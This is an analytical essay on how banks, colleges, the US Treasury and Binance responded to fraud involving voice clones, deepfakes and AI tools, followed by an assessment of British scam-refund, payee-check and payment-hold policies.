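Banks had good reason to like voice login, since callers otherwise prove who they are with numbers and personal details, which thieves can steal or guess. HSBC UK (2021) credited its Voice ID system with keeping almost £249 million from telephone fraudsters in a year, and said that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice".

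American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that in 2023 journalists at Vice and The Wall Street Journal used cloned voices to get past banks' voice checks. In May of that year Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, asked six large American firms what they were doing about the problem. Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics* lists JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Schwab among the six.

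HSBC has since gone both ways. Its Hong Kong bank stopped accepting Voice ID on August 18, 2024, about 15 months after Brown's letter, and moved phone customers to a six-digit PIN. HSBC's *Important notices* gives no reason for the change. But HSBC's *Voice ID*, a web page that was live in July 2026, still explains to British customers how to enroll, and HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs* covers the same service in the United Arab Emirates. Ulster Bank's *Voice ID* presents voice login as a replacement for the password. (Web pages sometimes outlive the services they describe, so these are weaker evidence than a dated announcement.)

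HMRC, the British tax authority, did not start enrolling voiceprints until July 7, 2025, according to its *Voice Biometrics Project* (2025). Fifteen days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint and that accepting one as authentication was "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Fortune, 2025). Altman is not a neutral judge, because he co-founded a company that verifies people by scanning their irises, but many specialists agreed that voiceprints were weak security. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that the industry had long known voice ID could be fooled.

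At least one large supplier, Amazon, has left the voice login market. It stopped taking new customers for its product in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026 as the end of support. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) blamed Amazon's lack of effort, so the withdrawal may have had little to do with voice cloning.

Schwab has kept voice login and defends it. Its article *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (June 2026) calls deepfakes "no match for sophisticated technology". Besides the voice, Schwab's system checks the caller's carrier, device and network, and monitors background noise for signs of a recording. These checks may reconcile Schwab's confidence with Altman's warning, since a clone can match the voiceprint perfectly and still fail because the call comes from an unfamiliar phone. However, Schwab has an interest in reassuring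 its clients, and the article contains no test results.

Most banks that changed anything seem to have followed Schwab's course. Mortensen describes banks combining a voiceprint with a PIN or a security question, and an executive at Stearns Bank argued for adding security layers instead of abandoning biometrics. JPMorgan Chase was working on defenses against fake voices on incoming calls, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*.

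Voice login clearly meets the second and third conditions. A PIN is an old technology that needs no model validation, and the bank alone decides how its customers log in. Unusually, the bank could have closed the attack window by turning off voice login.

The first condition is harder to judge. The journalists showed that cloning worked, but only on their own accounts. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024, which suggests that criminals were trying it by then. The number of attacks could still be small if it rose from a very low base, and not every attempt ends in theft. An intruder who passes the voice check may still need a PIN to move a large sum.

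The fourth condition is not met on the British evidence. Industry-wide losses from telephone banking fraud fell by more than half in 2025, to £7.9 million, while several banks still accepted voice login. HSBC's claimed saving of £249 million in a single year was more than 30 times that loss, though the two figures come from different years and HSBC did not explain how it calculated its own. If HSBC's figure is even roughly right, a British bank that dropped voice login in 2023 and went back to security numbers could have lost more to impostors without voice clones than it saved by preventing fraud with them.

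Shlomit Wagman, who used to lead a national financial crime agency, takes the opposite view in *AI-enabled bank fraud is a problem right now*. She calls voice login obsolete and notes that regulators once promoted it. Her case is stronger against a voiceprint used alone than against one used among several checks. HSBC is unusually well placed to settle the question, because it could compare telephone fraud in Hong Kong after August 2024 with telephone fraud in places where it kept Voice ID.

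### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and proposed a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Convinced by the call, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

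Hong Kong police said the company had lost HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million at the usual rate of roughly 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the company. Jagtiani and colleagues incorrectly put the loss at nearly HK$25 million, or $3.2 million. The CNN headline they cite gives $25 million, so they probably mistook US dollars for Hong Kong dollars and then converted the sum to US dollars.

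Jagtiani and colleagues also describe an earlier theft of $35 million, reported in October 2021, in which criminals used a synthetic imitation of an executive's voice to persuade a manager to approve the transfer. Arup's attackers added fake video and impersonated several colleagues at once. Police believed that the attackers had prepared the video in advance from public footage, in which case the fake executives could not have held much of a conversation.

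Few, if any, bank products would have stopped the payments. The bank had no access to the conferencing software used for the call, so it could not have run a deepfake detector on it. The employee was a real representative of the bank's customer and used the company's real credentials. A payee check passes any payment that gives the mule account's true name.

Transaction scoring had a better chance, because the transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each and a bank might well have flagged them if the five accounts were new to Arup. But a bank that followed up a flag by phoning the person who made the payment would have reached someone who believed they had just seen the chief financial officer approve it. Wagman wants banks to have the authority to stop a transaction even when it appears authorized. The bank would have needed a reason to disbelieve its customer to use that authority here,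 or a rule requiring somebody else at the company to confirm the payment.

The banks that held the five receiving accounts may have had the better opportunity to stop the fraud. An account that suddenly receives millions of dollars from an engineering firm and passes the money on looks suspicious even if the sender believes the payments are legitimate. Whether those banks could have acted in time depends on how quickly the money left and whether each bank saw only its own share of it.

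Arup could have stopped the fraud by phoning the chief financial officer on a number already in the company directory, or by requiring a second person who had not been on the video call to approve large payments. Holding the payments for several days might also have saved much of the money, since press reports of the police briefing say that the employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, by asking head office. A hold of that length would achieve little against a romance scam that lasts for months.

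Zack Rosebrock, who works on electronic crime at Schwab, says that AI deception "usually falls apart" when the target knows the person being imitated. But Arup's employee knew several of the people imitated and was still deceived. Familiarity may protect a family member in a long phone call better than it protects an employee who mostly listens while executives talk.

The Arup case meets the first condition, since the attackers had a convincing fake before the company had a procedure that could withstand one. It also meets the second, because calling back works however good the fake is. It meets the third only if the institution in question is Arup, whose money was at stake, rather than the bank. This distinction affects the remedy, because faster procurement at the sending bank would probably have changed nothing, while Arup could have adopted a new payment rule without procuring anything.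 A single theft can't satisfy the fourth condition, and British losses from fake-boss fraud fell by half in the year after Arup confirmed its case.

### Fake students in California

California's community colleges accept nearly everyone who applies, and many of their courses are online. Tuition is low, so a student with a federal grant or loan receives much of the money directly for living costs. A fraudster can apply under a stolen identity, enroll in an online class, hand in enough work to look like a real student, and leave once the aid arrives.

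The scheme predates ChatGPT. In 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 65,000 fake students had applied for aid at California's community colleges. A simple bot is enough to fill in thousands of forms. Generative AI helps with the next stage, which is keeping a fake student enrolled until the aid is paid. A chatbot can write an introduction for the class discussion board or complete an early assignment.

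The Associated Press obtained the colleges' fraud reports for 2024 through a public records request. They contain 1.2 million fraudulent applications, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrollments. Criminals took at least $11.1 million in aid that the colleges could not recover.

| Stage in 2024 | Number | Per fraudulent application |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications | 1.2 million | |
| Suspected fake enrollments | 223,000 | 19% |
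| Aid stolen and not recovered | $11.1 million | $9.25 |

By these figures, the colleges stopped more than four in five fake applicants before enrollment and most of the rest before payment. If each successful fraudster took $3,000, only about one application in 320 succeeded. An average return of $9.25 per application would hardly be worth a person's time to fill in the form and do the coursework, but it could easily be worthwhile for someone using software. Murphy and Stone predicted this effect for neglected companies.

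In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check the identities of about 125,000 of the first-time aid applicants for the summer term. These applicants had to show a government photo ID in person or on a live video call. The department described this as a temporary measure while it prepared its own screening for the fall.

The federal requirement came nearly four years after the 2021 reports, but colleges had some defenses in the meantime. They had long checked documents in person, and many added screening software during those years. The case still fits the hypothesis better than voice login or Arup does, because fraudsters were ready first, a partial defense was available, and it was up to the colleges and the department to apply it.

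The colleges also had reasons besides budgets to hesitate. They exist partly to admit people whom other institutions turn away. A homeless applicant may have no current ID, and someone who lives three hours from campus can't easily show one in person. A strict check would have kept out some of these students along with the bots. But fake students take places in classes that real ones need, and victims of identity theft can end up with loans they never took out.

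Video calls may not remain a reliable identity check for long. The department accepted a video call as proof of identity 17 months after Arup lost $25 million on a deepfake video call. A fraudster applying for a few thousand dollars can spend less on a fake than one pursuing $25 million, which delays the threat, but convincing fakes have been getting cheaper. A college employee can at least test the applicant, which nobody did at Arup, by asking an unexpected question or having them tilt the ID card.

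On the fourth condition, the colleges' reports do not show whether colleges with stricter checks lost less. Counts of suspected fraud also rise when colleges get better at detecting it. A useful study would compare colleges that required ID early with similar ones that didn't, using the amount of aid each paid to students later found to be fictitious.

### The Treasury's hunt for bad checks

Public bodies can adopt AI quickly. In October 2022, the start of its 2023 fiscal year, the US Treasury began using machine learning to detect fraud involving checks it issues. Thieves steal these checks from the mail and alter the name or amount, forge an endorsement, or print copies. None of this requires AI, so the Treasury adopted AI mostly against criminals who had not adopted it.

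The Treasury said that check fraud nationwide had risen 385% since the pandemic. It responded fairly quickly, adopting a new process within about two years of the surge. In February 2024, it announced that the process had recovered $375 million in its first year.

In October 2024, the Treasury announced that its improved processes had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. Its own breakdown does not attribute all of the $4 billion to AI, although headlines often did.

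| What the Treasury did | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identified and prioritized high-risk transactions | $2.5 billion | Prevented |
| Found check fraud faster with machine learning | $1 billion | Recovered |
| Expanded risk-based screening | $500 million | Prevented |
| Changed how it schedules payments | $180 million | Prevented |

Machine learning on checks accounts for about 24% of the total. Recovered amounts are much easier to count than prevented amounts, because a recovery is money the Treasury got back, while the value of a payment it never sent depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

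The Treasury can recover money lost to check fraud without the thief losing anything, because a bank that accepts a forged or altered Treasury check may have to return the money under federal rules. Suppose thieves cash $2 billion in bad checks in each of two years, and the Treasury recovers $375 million in the first and $1 billion in the second. The government is $625 million better off in the second year than in the first, and the banks may be up to $625 million worse off, but the thieves have stolen the same amount.

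Fast detection can still keep money from thieves. If the Treasury spots a forged check within hours, the bank that took the deposit may be able to freeze the account before anyone empties it. Banks that have to pay for bad checks also have more reason to examine later ones. The share of recovered money that came from thieves' accounts would therefore be a better measure of success than the total recovered.

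The rise from $375 million to $1 billion is also ambiguous. The software may have improved, there may have been more fraud to find, or the Treasury may have been working through bad checks from earlier years. Comparing the value of forged checks that banks cashed with the value of all checks the Treasury issued would help to separate these explanations.

The Treasury case meets the first three conditions: thieves had their method first, a defense existed, and the Treasury could deploy it. The recovery figures can't establish the fourth because they count only the fraud the defense caught.

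The Treasury probably moved fast because it already had the data it needed and didn't have to negotiate for it. It knows the number, payee and amount of every check it writes, so it can compare each one that comes back with its own records. Card issuers had the same advantage in the 1990s. A mistake also does relatively little harm, since the first consequence of wrongly flagging a check can be a query to a bank, whereas Michigan's MiDAS software sent claimants penalties.

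### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Binance published a preliminary account within a week, so the timing of the attack is unusually well documented.

The intrusion at Binance began in June, when an engineer on its wallet team searched online for an AI coding product. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the engineer ended up with a tampered installer for Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues.

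In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer on a recruitment platform, and several rounds of interviews followed, including a video call with a supposed chief executive. The company did not exist (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). The engineer then downloaded a coding test onto a work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software failed to detect.

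On October 20 the attackers used that computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers. On one device they found a token, a kind of digital key, that let its holder deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other coins.

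The FBI and the Secret Service blamed the Binance theft on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). North Korea denies it. Binance promised to cover the loss, and by November 3 about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted.

This was mostly a hack, and it counts as fraud only because a fake recruiter deceived an engineer along the way. It belongs here because of what it implies about adopting AI quickly. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, put it this way in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*: "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI." The victim had it. Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned software package, a false recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission,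 and says none of them needed a model. (Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls.)

Binance was not slow to adopt AI against fraud. The Block's *Binance says AI security systems prevented $10.5 billion in user losses* covers the exchange's earlier claims about its AI defenses against scams and phishing. Those systems protected customers, but the thieves got in through employees. A survey asking whether Binance used AI against fraud would have correctly recorded a yes, but that answer would not have helped predict this theft.

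An internal AI tool can read documents or act on systems for employees, and whoever controls an employee's computer may be able to use it the same way. If the tool can reach ten systems that the employee could not reach alone, an intruder may gain access to those ten as well. Binance's findings don't establish how much the tools contributed, since a patient attacker might have reached the two wallet engineers through the compromised computer anyway.

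The Binance case therefore reverses the usual order. The company adopted a capability before it adopted adequate limits on it, and the attackers exploited the gap. The first condition holds in a modified form, because the attackers were ready to misuse the tool before Binance was ready to contain it. Binance could have used narrower permissions and separate machines for untrusted code. Segal points out that a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards, would have contained the coding test at no cost. Binance could have required one. After the theft, it rebuilt its AI tools and the affected wallet system.

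The fourth condition would need a comparison between exchanges that gave their internal AI tools wide access and exchanges that didn't. Segal believes this is the first large public incident of its kind, so there is nothing yet to compare it with.

A human reviewer could have done little in the four minutes it took the XRP to leave. There was more time to detect the intrusion, because the attackers had been on the wallet engineers' devices for nine days and on the job seeker's for longer. Binance said the transfers bypassed its usual withdrawal process, so a hold in that process would not have delayed them. A delay protects money only if it applies at the last step before the money leaves, whichever route the request takes.

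The aftermath complicates the earlier evidence that criminals struggle to automate laundering. Greig describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions as the thieves swapped the stolen coins. Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, adds that the authorities expected them to keep using decentralized platforms and instant-swap services. Simple scripts can make these swaps without AI. A state-backed group moving cryptocurrency is evidently less constrained in laundering than a gang that depends on mule accounts, although 45% of what it stole was frozen within days.

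### Old defenses and missing cases

The dates allow a rough comparison of how long each institution went without a defense it could have had.

| Case | Attack shown or in use | Defense available | Defense deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice login | 2023 | PIN, long before | HSBC Hong Kong in August 2024; others added checks or kept voice |
| Arup | January 2024 | Call-back or second approver, long before | Not in time for these payments |
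| California student aid | By 2021 | Photo ID check, long before | Federal requirement in June 2025 |
| Treasury checks | Surge after 2020 | Machine learning, by October 2022 | October 2022 |
| Binance | October 2026 | Narrow permissions and isolated machines, long before | After the theft |

Only the Treasury needed a new AI model. Each of the others could have used a procedure or restriction that existed before the attack. Surveys of AI adoption would miss these four defenses, and faster approval of AI products would not have provided any of them.

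As far as the evidence shows, these institutions delayed because they were reluctant to give up a convenience. Voice login spares callers a PIN, and open admission lets students enroll in minutes. Employees feel foolish calling the chief financial officer to confirm a conversation they have just had. The Treasury's software, by contrast, barely inconvenienced honest people. These cases suggest that an institution's lag depends on how much the defense inconveniences its customers and staff, as well as on how long the paperwork takes. However, five cases are far too few to establish this, and they are not a representative sample.

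Fraud cases become public when someone has a reason to publicize them or cannot hide them. Police described the Arup theft more than three months before the company confirmed that it was the victim. California's figures came from a public records request, which reporters can make to public colleges but not to private banks. Binance could hardly have kept its case quiet, since anyone can see large transfers on public blockchains and the exchange had to suspend withdrawals.

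Banks rarely face that pressure. In American Banker's survey of 125 banking and payments executives in spring 2025, a third said their institutions had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes in response. Hardly any of those attacks have been publicly reported with the bank's name, the date and the amount involved. HSBC Hong Kong may have dropped Voice ID because of an attack, or because few customers used it.

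Employees can hide incidents even from their own companies. Segal observes that to report a suspected fake job interview, a worker has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop. There is no evidence that this happened at Binance. Segal recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Until they do, records of such attacks will tend to start late, and a delay in reporting can look like a delay in adopting defenses.

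The public also hears about only some of the successes. The Treasury announced its use of machine learning 16 months after it began, once it had good results to report. An agency whose new software recovered nothing would have had little reason to announce it. Bank defenses that work produce no news story, because an attacker who fails a voice check hangs up.

Case reports overrepresent dramatic failures and impressive recoveries. They also favor novel methods, since theft by deepfake gets international coverage that theft by stolen password usually doesn't. Case reports can't show how often slow adoption leads to a loss, because they leave out the slow adopters who lost nothing. They are more useful for showing who could have stopped a given fraud and how.

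## Policies with measured results: reimbursement, payee checks and payment delays

In most of the dated cases, the institution could have used a defense that already existed, but using it would have inconvenienced customers or staff. Governments can make banks more likely to use such defenses by making them reimburse scam victims, by requiring a particular check, or by allowing them to hold suspicious payments. Britain has done all three, and its refund rule gives a fairly direct test of whether banks adopt defenses sooner when they bear the losses.

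### Making both banks pay

Since October 7, 2024, British banks have generally had to refund victims of APP fraud within five business days. The bank that received the money covers half of the refund. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that make domestic payments. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) lowered this limit from £415,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

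Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers the rule's first year. The regulator, the PSR, commissioned this review of its own policy. Before the rule, many large banks followed a voluntary refund code. Members refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms refunded far less. The banks that received the scam payments generally paid nothing toward refunds.

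Suppose a customer sends £10,000 to a money mule's account at another bank. Under the old code, the sending bank would have refunded about £6,800 on average. Under the new rule, each bank pays £5,000 before the optional deduction. The largest change is for the receiving bank, which used to lose nothing by leaving the mule's account open.

The rule makes it expensive for a receiving bank to delay adopting fraud controls, which would otherwise cost it almost nothing. If a bank receives £1 million of refundable scam money a month, its share of the refunds is £500,000. A mule detector that stops 40% of that scam money would save the bank £200,000 a month, so spending nine months on validation would cost it £1.8 million.

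Banks responded to the rule. Most of the 23 firms that gave Frontier data reported better monitoring of payments and accounts, and 12 used outside providers. One firm that had not followed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that already refunded victims tended to say that the rule sped up existing plans. One said that without the rule, it would not have made major changes to its mule controls while another large program was under way.

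These accounts suggest that adoption lag depends partly on who pays. They don't show how many months the rule cut from the lag, because Frontier classified the types of action firms took but did not publish when each tool went into use. Firms also said they were responding to more sophisticated scams and trying to keep customers' trust.

### Whether fraud fell

Frontier compared scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, from April to December 2023 with those from October 2024 to September 2025. It dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only scams reported within six months, so that victims in both periods had the same time to report. After adjusting for the season, it found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the later period, a reduction of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million of payments fell from £181 to £116.

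The rule applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group of British banks to use as a comparison. The closest substitute is to compare firms that had a lot to lose from the rule with firms that had little.

| Change in fraud as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates before | Five firms with the lowest rates before |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Fell 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or not at all |
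| Scam money sent | Fell 43% to 88% | Between a 36% fall and a 64% rise |

The incentive should produce this pattern, but chance could produce some of it. A small firm may have had a high rate in 2023 because one gang favored it, and the rate would then have fallen when the gang moved on. Still, before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their payments, as the best ones. Gaps that wide probably reflect real differences in controls.

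A bigger problem is that losses were falling before the refund rule began. PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026) puts APP losses at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. Frontier treats January to September 2024 as a transition period because the final rules came out in December 2023. If banks were preparing for the rule, the early fall is good evidence that the prospect of paying sped up adoption. If losses were falling for other reasons, the rule deserves credit for much less than £73 million. Frontier acknowledges that it can't separate the rule's effect from other changes.

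### What the 88% figure covers

The share of losses that victims get back depends heavily on which losses the calculation includes.

| Share refunded | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Claims within the rule's scope | PSR, July 2026 |
| 88% | Losses within the rule's scope, first year | UK Finance, citing the PSR |
| 65% | Domestic consumer losses over Faster Payments, including some the rule excludes | Frontier |
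| 61% | All APP losses in 2025, including businesses' losses and international payments | UK Finance |

Frontier's comparable figure from before the rule was 54%, so the rate rose by 11 percentage points, much less than the 88% might suggest. The broadest rate, the share of all APP losses that victims got back, hardly moved. It was already about 62% in 2023, based on UK Finance's figures for each type of scam. One likely reason is that international payments, which the rule excludes, made up a larger share of losses in 2025. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently. The PSR wants firms to apply the rule more consistently and, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), planned a formal consultation for December 2026.

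A refund moves the loss from the victim to the banks but doesn't take the money back from the criminal. Frontier found that sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. The offense-defense balance depends on whether the rule made scams less profitable, so the fall in fraud matters more than the refund rate.

### Why reported losses rose anyway

UK Finance's total for APP losses rose 19% in 2025, the first full year of the rule. Much of the conflict with Frontier's result comes from how the two sources date losses. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, and investment scams may take 18 months on average to be discovered. Many of the investment scams in the 2025 total therefore began before the rule took effect. When Frontier grouped its own data by claim date and left out investment scams, its figures broadly matched UK Finance's.

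But late reporting explains only part of the rise. Investment scams added £63 million to the 2025 total, and UK Finance's figures also show that purchase scams and advance fee scams together added more than £42 million. In these scams, the victim pays a deposit or fee for something that never arrives, and usually finds out fairly quickly. Frontier itself found that the number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in these lower-value scams.

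Newer figures raise further doubt about whether the improvement has lasted. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports refunds of £72.6 million under the rule in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far and about 23% above the average of the previous three. The overall refund rate has stayed near 88%, so the losses behind those refunds have probably grown. Some of these claims will be for investment scams from a year or more earlier. But Business Quarter reports that losses from advance fee scams rose 73% in the first half of 2026, and late reporting is much less likely to explain that rise.

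**Less careful customers.** Critics of compulsory refunds worried that people would take more risks with money they expected to get back. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims for carelessness, but this is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to establish even when they suspect it. More informative evidence is that in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, since people who don't know about the rule can't count on a refund from it. In a PSR survey reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, though people who have just lost money may say that under any policy.

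The mix of scams also counts against the explanation that refunds made people careless. Victims can claim a refund whether a criminal poses as their bank or sells them a car that doesn't exist, so carelessness should have raised losses from both. But losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell to a record low in 2025.

The reimbursement rule does not cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Frontier estimates that individuals' losses through international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million.

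Between 2023 and 2025, UK Finance's total for APP fraud over Faster Payments grew by £81 million, while scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew by £94 million. If the total includes most of those payments, the remaining Faster Payments losses fell slightly. The comparison is rough because Frontier estimated the cryptocurrency figures by scaling up data from 13 firms, and banks don't all record these scams the same way.

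The rule didn't necessarily push criminals toward cryptocurrency, because losses involving cryptocurrency had been growing steadily since the spring of 2023. It is more likely to have caused the jump in international scams. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought criminals had changed their methods.

Whether the rule was worth its cost depends partly on how much of the fraud moved elsewhere. Frontier estimates that banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that victims have yet to report fell at the same rate, the benefit grows by £18 million. Even with that addition, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain if the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international losses. Frontier still expects a positive result because it thinks fraud would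 have grown without the rule.

UK Finance blames AI for creating a "lower barrier for entry" to fraud, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. If attacks grew quickly, the rule could have prevented a lot of fraud even while losses rose. Nobody can measure this directly without a reliable count of attempted APP scams.

Ireland is a loose comparison, because its banks had no equivalent duty to refund APP victims. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that losses there rose by more than a quarter in 2025, while Britain's losses from all payment fraud rose 4%. This fits the idea that British defenses held back a wider increase. But the two countries may count fraud differently, and one year of data from a much smaller market is weak evidence.

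### Checking the payee's name

In a payee check, the customer types the payee's name and account number, the sending bank asks the receiving bank whether they match, and the customer sees the answer before paying. The check doesn't need AI. A cloned voice doesn't help a criminal pass it, though it may help persuade the victim to ignore a mismatch.

Britain's largest banking groups introduced the payee check from 2020, covering about 90% of the relevant transactions. UK Finance has no comparable APP figures from before that year, so a proper before-and-after test isn't possible. Malicious payee scams are a useful comparison group, since the check does little to stop them.

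| British APP losses | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | Change, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £220m | £284m | £139m | Down 37% |
| Malicious payee | £200m | £299m | £437m | Up 118% |

The two types have diverged as we would expect if the check worked. But redirection losses rose by 29% in 2021, when most payments already had the check, before falling. Perhaps customers needed time to take the warnings seriously, or the pandemic brought so many scams that they hid the benefit. UK Finance also attributes part of the later fall to advertising campaigns and other warnings. The check probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

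Its spread shows how slowly institutions can adopt even a simple defense.

| Where | Start of the name check | Time after Britain's largest banks |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2017 | About 3 years earlier |
| Britain, largest banking groups | 2020 | |
| Britain, further firms | October 2023 and October 2024 | 3 to 4 years |
| Australia, national service | Rollout from mid-2025 | About 5 years |
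| European Union, euro-area banks | October 2025 | About 5 years |

Five years is much longer than the 21 months in the worked example, even though the technology already existed. The delay was partly because a bank can't adopt a payee check alone. The sending bank needs the receiving bank to confirm the name, so the first bank to build the system gains nothing until others join. Meanwhile, criminals can open mule accounts at the banks that haven't joined.

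A common deadline, like the one the EU set by law, can solve that problem, though faster procurement at a single bank would not. The delay also did harm without attackers needing any new technology, since criminals have long been able to email false invoices. If the British pattern holds, redirection losses in the euro area should fall relative to losses from investment and purchase scams.

### Holding a payment

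Jagtiani and colleagues, writing for the Philadelphia Fed in March 2026, argue that banks gain more from extra time to act than from slightly better predictions. They recommend scoring a payment before the money leaves and pausing it when the risk is unclear. They also suggest using several different models, not all trained on the same data, and treating differences in their results as a reason to slow down. The article cites the property company Zillow as a warning. Its home-buying models all relied on prices continuing to rise, and they failed together when the market slowed in 2021.

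Jagtiani and colleagues cite an American industry survey in which only 22% of organizations recovered at least three-quarters of what they lost to payment fraud in 2024, down from 41% the year before. This low recovery rate supports the case for acting before the money leaves.

A longer payment hold can prevent more thefts than better detection software when the bank already detects most scams but persuades few customers to stop. Suppose 100 customers try to pay scammers. The bank's software flags 70 of the payments, and staff persuade 30% of those customers to stop, which prevents 21 thefts. Better software that flags 80 payments would prevent 24 thefts, while a longer hold that raises the staff's success rate to 40% would prevent 28. At a bank that flags only 30 payments but persuades 70% of the customers, flagging 10 more payments would prevent more thefts than raising the success rate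 by 10 percentage points. Large banks facing investment scams may well have good detection and poor persuasion, in which case they would gain more from longer holds.

UK Finance's revised figures no longer show the fall in British APP fraud that the article cites. Jagtiani and colleagues report that losses fell 2% in 2024, to just over £450 million, and that cases fell 20%. They credit better detection and interventions that interrupt payments. UK Finance now shows almost no change in the number of cases. It puts 2024 losses at £484.0 million, about 5% above 2023, and a 19% rise followed in 2025.

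That doesn't refute the argument, because the totals didn't measure delays. When losses are counted by the date of the scam, they do seem to have fallen in 2024, and payment holds were among the measures banks described to Frontier. But banks added holds alongside new software, warnings and specialist staff, so the fall can't show that time mattered more than prediction.

Since October 30, 2024, British law has also let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than before while it investigates. The change came about three weeks after the refund rule, so national figures can't separate their effects. The two probably reinforce each other, since a bank that must refund scam victims has more reason to delay suspicious payments.

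Criminals can adapt to holds that depend on the size of a payment. In advance fee scams, the average victim made 2.3 payments in 2024 and 3.5 in 2025, while the average payment fell from about £870 to £700. Scammers may be splitting payments to avoid attention, or they may have found that victims will pay more than once. Some banks told Frontier that they had moved away from simple thresholds and now also consider the type of scam and the customer's risk.

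Holds don't seem to have put people off instant payments. Use of Faster Payments kept growing, and the added inconvenience fell mainly on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Before the refund rule began, the PSR estimated that delays and other friction would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier did not measure the actual cost, but £25 million a year would cancel most or all of the rule's £17 million to £29 million net benefit.

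### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began on December 16, 2024, makes an institution pay only if it neglects a listed duty. Banks must, for example, impose a 12-hour cooling-off period after a customer activates a new digital security token, so that a thief who has just taken over an account can't make high-risk changes immediately. Phone companies must filter scam texts. A bank that neglects its duties bears the loss. If the bank complied but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays, and if both complied, the customer does.

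Under the British rule, a bank saves money whenever it prevents a refundable scam, by any method. A bank in Singapore avoids liability by completing the list, so the framework gives it little reason to buy a newer defense until regulators add it. Some of the adoption lag then comes from regulators' delay in updating the list, but banks know exactly what they have to install.

The Singapore police reported scam losses of about S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than a year earlier. The framework can explain little of that fall, because it covers phishing in which a thief steals login details and makes the payment, and excludes scams in which victims send the money themselves. Singapore's results are therefore weak evidence of whether shared liability would reduce investment or romance scams.

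Australia reduced its scam losses without compulsory refunds. Its National Anti-Scam Centre opened in July 2023 to share reports among banks, phone companies, online platforms and police. Australians' reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Over the same two years, the losses Americans reported to the FBI rose by about 60%, so a worldwide decline in scams probably doesn't explain Australia's drop.

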